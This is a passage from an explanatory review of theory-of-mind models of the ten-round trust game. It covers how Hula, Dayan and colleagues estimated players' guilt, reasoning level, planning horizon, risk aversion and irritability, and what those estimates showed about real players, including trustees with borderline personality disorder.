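Greedy players mostly failed to cooperate. Two greedy players at the higher levels began well, but the trustee took too much and the investments collapsed. The level-0 greedy investor sent little throughout, even after coming to believe that the trustee was guilty. Hula and colleagues present this as near-indifference to the partner's type, but the investor may also have sent little because it learned slowly. Under the choice probabilities used in the earlier examples, an investor who assigns a 54 percent probability to a guilty trustee, 31 percent to a pragmatic one and 15 percent to a greedy one expects only about $13 back from an investment of $15. That investor expects to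 lose money even though it believes the trustee is probably guilty.

### Can the method recover players it already knows?

Hula and colleagues use the model to estimate a player's guilt, level and horizon from the player's ten choices. They calculate how probable those choices would be under each combination of the three, and pick the combination that makes them most probable. The procedure can be tested on simulated players whose characteristics are known.

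Ray and colleagues tested their classifier on 450 simulated pairs. They deliberately gave the trustees guilt values from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, although the classifier allowed only 0.3 and 0.7. It still correctly sorted the trustees into cooperative and uncooperative groups, but it tended to mistake level-1 trustees for level-2 trustees, which are identical to them.

The 2015 test used 2,025 games and left out the duplicate levels. The procedure recovered guilt very reliably. It still tended to overestimate the trustee's level slightly, so the duplicates may not have been the only cause of that bias.

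The largest errors concerned the planning horizon. When an investor with P = 7 played a trustee with P = 2, the procedure often estimated the investor's horizon as P = 2 too. A trustee who exploits early gives the investor no long cooperation to plan for, so far-sighted and short-sighted investors make similar choices. This suggests that the trustee's short horizon, more than the investor's, caused the lack of trust in the third row of the table. Such errors were much less of a problem when the roles were reversed, because trustees mainly react to what they receive and an impulsive investor disrupts their play less.

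The estimate might sometimes be right about real people. Planning takes effort, and Hula and colleagues suggest that an investor who notices that the trustee is impulsive may actually stop looking so far ahead. Researchers can't tell from ten rounds of play whether an investor has stopped planning or is still planning in a way that no longer shows in their choices. An estimated horizon therefore describes how a person plays with a particular partner, and treating it as a fixed trait would be risky.

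Hula and colleagues interpret P as a measure of how consistently someone carries out a strategy, as well as how far they look ahead. The softmax rule also supports this reading. Differences between action values tend to grow as a player considers more rounds, so with β fixed, a player with a longer horizon will usually choose less randomly. Someone who plays consistently for another reason could therefore appear to plan far ahead.

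### Exact calculation with a shorter horizon

Three years later, in *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) gave up sampling and went back to calculating the whole tree. Their program stores the results for each level in memory and reuses them for the next level up. Computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of levels, rather than exponentially as in other methods for interactive POMDPs.

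The program needs so much memory that it can plan only four rounds ahead. With that horizon, it simulates a full ten-round game between a level-4 investor and a level-3 trustee in under two minutes, using 0.8 gigabytes. The results contain no sampling error, so the same history always gives the same choice probabilities. The shorter horizon also made it feasible for the model to have players infer a second hidden trait in their partner besides guilt, and the new model estimates β for each player instead of fixing it.

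In the preprint of the same title, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017) tested whether the new limits lose anything important. They simulated pragmatic investors and trustees one level apart, with investors up to level 8 and trustees up to level 7, and saw no new kind of behaviour above level 4. With P = 4, they reproduced the main patterns seen with P = 7, in which the trustee coaxes a level-0 investor and exploits them late in the game, while a level-2 investor resists. A trustee with P = 2 again exploited too early, and a trustee with P = 4 deceived a level-2 investor with P = 2.

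These comparisons are based on the shape of average play over 200 games, mostly between pragmatic players, so they could miss rarer or subtler strategies. The 2018 paper acknowledges that the cap may have removed some more complex behaviour. The cap also prevents the model from distinguishing a player who looks four rounds ahead from one who plans the whole game, because the highest estimate it can give is P = 4.

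## What the models found in real players, and what they missed

Researchers have also applied the fitting procedure described earlier to real players. They usually report the model's fit as a negative log-likelihood. To calculate it, they add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to a player's ten choices and reverse the sign, so a lower score means a better fit. Guessing at random among five actions gives each choice a probability of 20 percent, for a total score of 16.1. A score of 11.7 corresponds to about 31 percent per choice.

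### Sorting players into types and levels

Ray and colleagues classified 102 pairs of students, 48 who stayed anonymous and 54 who met before the game. The model classed 48 percent of the anonymous trustees as cooperative, but only 30 percent of the trustees who had met their investor. Investors got back $1.20 for each dollar they sent to an anonymous trustee and $1.09 for each dollar sent to one they had met. The results agree, but this is modest evidence for the model because it bases its classification on those same repayments.

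Xiang and colleagues extended the analysis to 195 pairs by adding 55 trustees with borderline personality disorder, which is marked by unstable relationships and sudden losses of trust, and 38 healthy trustees of similar socio-economic status. All the investors were healthy, and the model's average score for them was 11.9. A reinforcement-learning model, in which investors gradually come to favour choices that were rewarded, did no better than guessing.

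| Estimated level | Investors | Typical investments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | Start low and stay low |
| 1 | 49 | Start high and stay high |
| 2 | 44 | Start high and fall near the end |

Investors at levels 1 and 2 earned significantly more than those at level 0, but the two higher levels did not differ significantly from each other.

This seems to contradict the later proof that level 0 and level 1 investors behave identically. Hula and colleagues explained why when they reanalysed the data in 2015. The 2012 program had not let level 0 investors learn, so their beliefs about the trustee stayed uniform for the whole game. The 49 investors classed as level 1 therefore correspond roughly to the later model's level 0, and the 102 classed as level 0 to someone who never revises their opinion of the trustee. The difference between the two groups is better described as whether they learned about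 the trustee than as an extra step of reasoning.

Whether half the investors failed to learn is also uncertain. When Hula and colleagues let the level 0 investors learn in the 2012 model, the model predicted investors' choices worse than guessing did. But it used an inverse temperature (β) of 1, which makes choices nearly deterministic. With β at 1/3, a model in which every investor learns fitted slightly better than the 2012 model.

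### Two kinds of surprise in the brain

The investors played the game in a brain scanner. Xiang and colleagues looked for responses in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds when a reward differs from what a person expected. They calculated two prediction errors for each round:

- **First-order error:** the difference between what the trustee returned and what the investor expected.
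- **Second-order error:** the difference between what the investor sent and what the investor thought the trustee was expecting.

The investor can work out the second-order error before the trustee replies.

In level 0 investors, the striatum responded more strongly in rounds with large first-order errors than in rounds with small ones. Xiang and colleagues found no such response at levels 1 and 2. They found that the striatum responded to second-order errors only at level 2. The right temporoparietal junction, an area that earlier studies had linked to reasoning about other people's beliefs, responded more to first-order errors in level 2 investors than in level 0 investors.

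Direct comparisons between the groups support part of the pattern. They are needed because finding a response in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially when one has twice as many people. Level 0 investors had a stronger striatal response to first-order errors than level 1 investors, and level 2 investors had a stronger response to second-order errors than level 0 investors. Smaller errors can't explain why the higher levels showed no response to first-order errors, because the errors varied more at those levels than at level 0.

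The second-order result is more useful for the theory. An investor who sends more than the trustee expects can hope for a larger return, so the investor's brain may treat the trustee's pleasant surprise as a future reward. Only an investor who models the trustee's beliefs could do this. The first-order result is harder to interpret, because Xiang and colleagues suggest that naive players use these errors to adjust their own behaviour, but the model used to identify these players assumes they learn nothing about the trustee.

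### Refitting the same games

The 2015 method barely changed the average score for investors, which went from 11.98 to 11.7. For trustees it fell from 15.6, which was not significantly better than guessing, to 11.7. Longer planning can't explain all of the improvement, because a version with the horizon fixed at P = 2 also beat guessing. The lower β probably helped too, by making the model's predictions less confident. Confident predictions raise the score sharply when they are wrong, since a choice given a 1 percent chance adds 4.6, compared with 1.6 for a guess.

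Because the new model could predict trustees' behavior, Hula and colleagues could also compare estimated guilt between groups of trustees. Trustees with borderline personality disorder had significantly lower estimated guilt than anonymous healthy trustees.

Investors who played trustees with borderline personality disorder or low socio-economic status had significantly shorter estimated planning horizons than those who played anonymous healthy trustees. Investors who had met their trustee had lower theory-of-mind levels, but their horizons were not significantly shorter. Hula and colleagues suggest that people who have just met their partner think less about possible deception but still play consistently, whereas trustees in the other two groups disrupt the investor's play.

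This would make the planning horizon partly a reaction to the partner. Alternatively, as the simulations showed, an investor might plan just as far ahead as before but have no chance to show it when the trustee is erratic.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because the investors with shorter horizons differed from the others in background as well as in whom they played. The investors who played anonymous healthy trustees were students from Caltech and Baylor College of Medicine. For the other two groups, Xiang and colleagues had recruited investors whose socio-economic status matched that of the trustees. The same problem affects the 2012 finding that investors reasoned less deeply with borderline trustees. Researchers would need to watch the same people play several kinds of partner to separate a trait from a reaction to the partner.

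### Sudden breakdowns

In 2018, Hula and colleagues examined what the model got wrong. They used 93 pairs, in which 55 trustees had borderline personality disorder and 38 were healthy people of similar age, gender, IQ and socio-economic status. They simulated each pair with its best-fitting parameters.

The simulated investors sent borderline trustees about 30 percent more than the real investors did. Simulated healthy trustees returned less than the real ones. The simulated borderline trustees seemed to return about the right amount, but only because they had received too much.

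The model also missed sudden breakdowns in cooperation. In one real game, a borderline trustee returned little in round 3, and the investor sent nothing in round 4. The same thing happened in rounds 6 and 7. A generous return in round 8 persuaded the investor to keep sending small sums, and the trustee kept everything in round 10. Hula and colleagues simulated this investor 200 times, giving the model the real history before each choice. The simulated investor sent nothing in only 11 percent of runs in round 4 and 13.5 percent in round 7.

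The slow learning rule described earlier may be part of the problem, since it keeps the model's players patient after a bad return. Hula and colleagues instead concluded that the model lacked two features of real players, which they called risk aversion and irritation.

### Adding risk aversion and irritation

The first addition is a number, ω, that multiplies the money the investor keeps. The second is an irritated state that can partly or fully take over a player's choices:

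```
investor's payoff     =  ω × (20 − I) + R
chance of an action   =  (1 − v) × calm chance + v × irritated chance
```

An investor with no guilt who sends $20 and gets back half of the tripled money receives $30. If ω is 1.6, keeping the $20 would have been worth 32, so this investor prefers to send nothing even to a trustee who reliably returns half. Trustees don't have an ω of their own, but each assumes a fixed value for the investor's. A trustee who assumes a value above 1.4 expects investments too small to make building trust worthwhile.

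"Risk aversion" is a slightly misleading name, because the formula contains no uncertainty. This investor would also turn down a guaranteed $30. Hula and colleagues describe such people as treating part of the $20 as exclusively theirs. The parameter may also capture some of the envy that the earlier models left out.

An irritated player has no guilt, doesn't plan ahead and ignores everything they have learned about the partner. The weight v on irritated play starts at zero. It rises by ζ, an amount that varies from player to player, whenever the partner does worse than expected, and falls by the same amount when the partner does better. Suppose an investor with ζ = 0.5 would send nothing 10 percent of the time when calm and 80 percent of the time when irritated. After one disappointing return, the chance of sending nothing is 45 percent. After two, it is 80 percent.

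Players also try to infer whether their partner is irritable, but they don't foresee their own irritation. In one simulation, Hula and colleagues forced the trustee to make a poor return in round 2, and the investor retaliated in round 3. A trustee who knew that investors can become irritated recognised the retaliation as a warning and returned more than expected in round 4, and cooperation recovered. A trustee who did not consider irritation missed this chance to restore cooperation, and investments stayed low for the rest of the game.

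In the original interactive POMDP framework, one player's actions could not change how another evaluated outcomes. In the 2018 model, a bad return can change the investor's behaviour directly, as well as by lowering the investor's opinion of the trustee.

### How much better is the new model?

The additions improved the average scores considerably:

| Model | Investors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 12.96 | 11.37 |
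| With risk aversion and an individual β | 9.68 | 9.5 |
| With irritation as well | 8.4 | 7.6 |

In the final scores, the model typically gave a probability of 43 percent to the choice an investor made and 47 percent to the choice a trustee made, compared with 20 percent by chance. Hula and colleagues describe these figures as the percentages of choices predicted. In the game described above, the simulated investor now sent nothing in 43 percent of runs in round 4 and 53 percent in round 7. Across the whole sample, simulated and real play no longer differed significantly.

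For investors, most of the improvement came before the model included irritation. Some of this earlier gain came from giving each player their own β, so risk aversion doesn't account for all of it.

The full model uses seven parameters to explain ten choices. Hula and colleagues call this uncomfortable, but point out that the parameters can generally be recovered from simulated play. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which doubles the negative log-likelihood and adds a penalty for each parameter. Their version, designed for small samples, adds about 0.46 per parameter and favours the full model, which scores 20.05 for investors. The more common version adds 2.3 per parameter, which would raise that score to 32.9, slightly worse than the 32.2 for guessing. The improvement therefore depends heavily on the penalty for complexity. Predicting choices that the researchers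 had not used to fit the model would be a more convincing test.

Investors' changes of behaviour can also be modelled without any reasoning about beliefs. *(Re)building Cooperation* (2026) uses data from people in the ten-round game to build a computerised investor that switches between three hidden states. This investor would be a natural alternative to compare with Dayan's model, though the paper doesn't test that model directly.

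### "Perilous" trustees

Hula and colleagues used the full model to ask why cooperation broke down more often with borderline trustees. Brooks King-Casas and colleagues, who published these games in 2008, had argued that healthy trustees respond to a falling investment by coaxing the investor back, and that many borderline trustees don't. Two possible reasons are that, by the model's estimates, borderline trustees more often had zero guilt and more often started out almost certain that investors don't get irritated. The model gives that belief a starting weight of 400, so ten rounds of evidence barely change it.

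Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Hula and colleagues then combined the two, calling a trustee "perilous" if either description applied. By this definition, 60 percent of the borderline trustees were perilous, compared with 29 percent of the healthy ones, and this difference remained significant after the correction. Once the researchers separated perilous trustees from the rest, average investments and returns no longer differed significantly between the borderline and healthy groups.

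The result suggests that the breakdowns came from a particular kind of trustee, who is more common among people with the disorder but also found among people without it. However, Hula and colleagues defined this category after seeing the differences in the same data, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on new players. Splitting the sample also left smaller groups, which made any remaining difference harder to detect.

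The difference in investors' planning found in 2015 was no longer significant in 2018. The two results may be consistent, because the comparison groups differed. The 2015 comparison group was students who played anonymous healthy trustees. The 2018 group was investors who played the matched healthy trustees, apparently the low-status group from 2015, which had also shown short horizons that year. The 2018 result therefore doesn't support the idea that borderline trustees in particular shorten an investor's planning.

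A newer study co-written by Dayan, *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* (Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), raises doubts about the low guilt of borderline trustees. It tested 50 people with the disorder and 53 without it. In some rounds, participants chose between 5 points each and 10 points for themselves with 5 for a partner. People with the disorder chose the equal split about 5 times in 12, compared with 3 in 12 for the others. If they had low guilt, they should have chosen it less often than the others. The partner in this game couldn't respond, so the low guilt in the trust game may reflect how people behave in a continuing exchange rather than a general indifference to fairness.

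Barnby and colleagues also found that healthy participants used their own preferences as a first guess about a new partner's. In Dayan's trust-game models, every player starts out treating all levels of guilt in the partner as equally likely, whatever their own level. If people also use themselves as a first guess in the trust game, the models give many healthy players the wrong starting beliefs.

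### Using the parameters to compare people

Later studies used the 2018 model to measure differences between investors. They replaced the trustee with a computer program that imitated real trustees' responses, so every investor faced the same kind of partner. This made it easier to attribute differences to the investors, although the program's replies still depended on what each investor did.

Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, tested 78 people, aged about 40, from the Abecedarian Project. The project had randomly assigned children from poor families in North Carolina to five years of intensive early education or to a control group. Those who had received the education had an average planning horizon of 2.45 rounds, compared with 2.01 among 252 adults from Roanoke, Virginia, who had not been in the project. Luo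 and colleagues conclude that the education led people to plan further ahead.

The randomised comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The project's control group had an average horizon of 2.08, not significantly different from 2.45, though it did have a significantly higher level of reasoning about others. The three groups invested and earned similar amounts, so the only evidence for the claimed differences in strategy comes from the model.

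In *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, Reiter, Hula and colleagues (2023) had 570 people aged 14 to 25 play the game twice, about 18 months apart. Participants invested more as they got older, but the increase was smaller in those who reported more family adversity. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Reiter and colleagues found that only risk aversion changed with age and only irritability was linked to adversity. Planning was linked to neither. Participants who reported more adversity also cut their investments more sharply after an unfair return, which supports the link between adversity and irritability without relying on the model.

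The full model again did better than simpler versions in this cohort, but it fitted less well than in 2018. It scored 26.56 on the same information criterion, compared with 20.05 for the earlier investors and 32.19 for guessing.

Risk aversion has been the more informative measure in this cohort. *Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021) reports that it explained a substantial part of the variation in how much the 784 participants invested in the first round of testing. Risk aversion was lower in older participants and those with higher IQs, and higher in people from poorer neighbourhoods. Reiter and colleagues checked whether it just measured a general dislike of gambling. Willingness to gamble in a separate, non-social task did not change significantly with age, and controlling for it did not remove the link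 between age and risk aversion in the trust game. The parameter seems to measure a reluctance to depend on another person, which is close to what most people would call a lack of trust.
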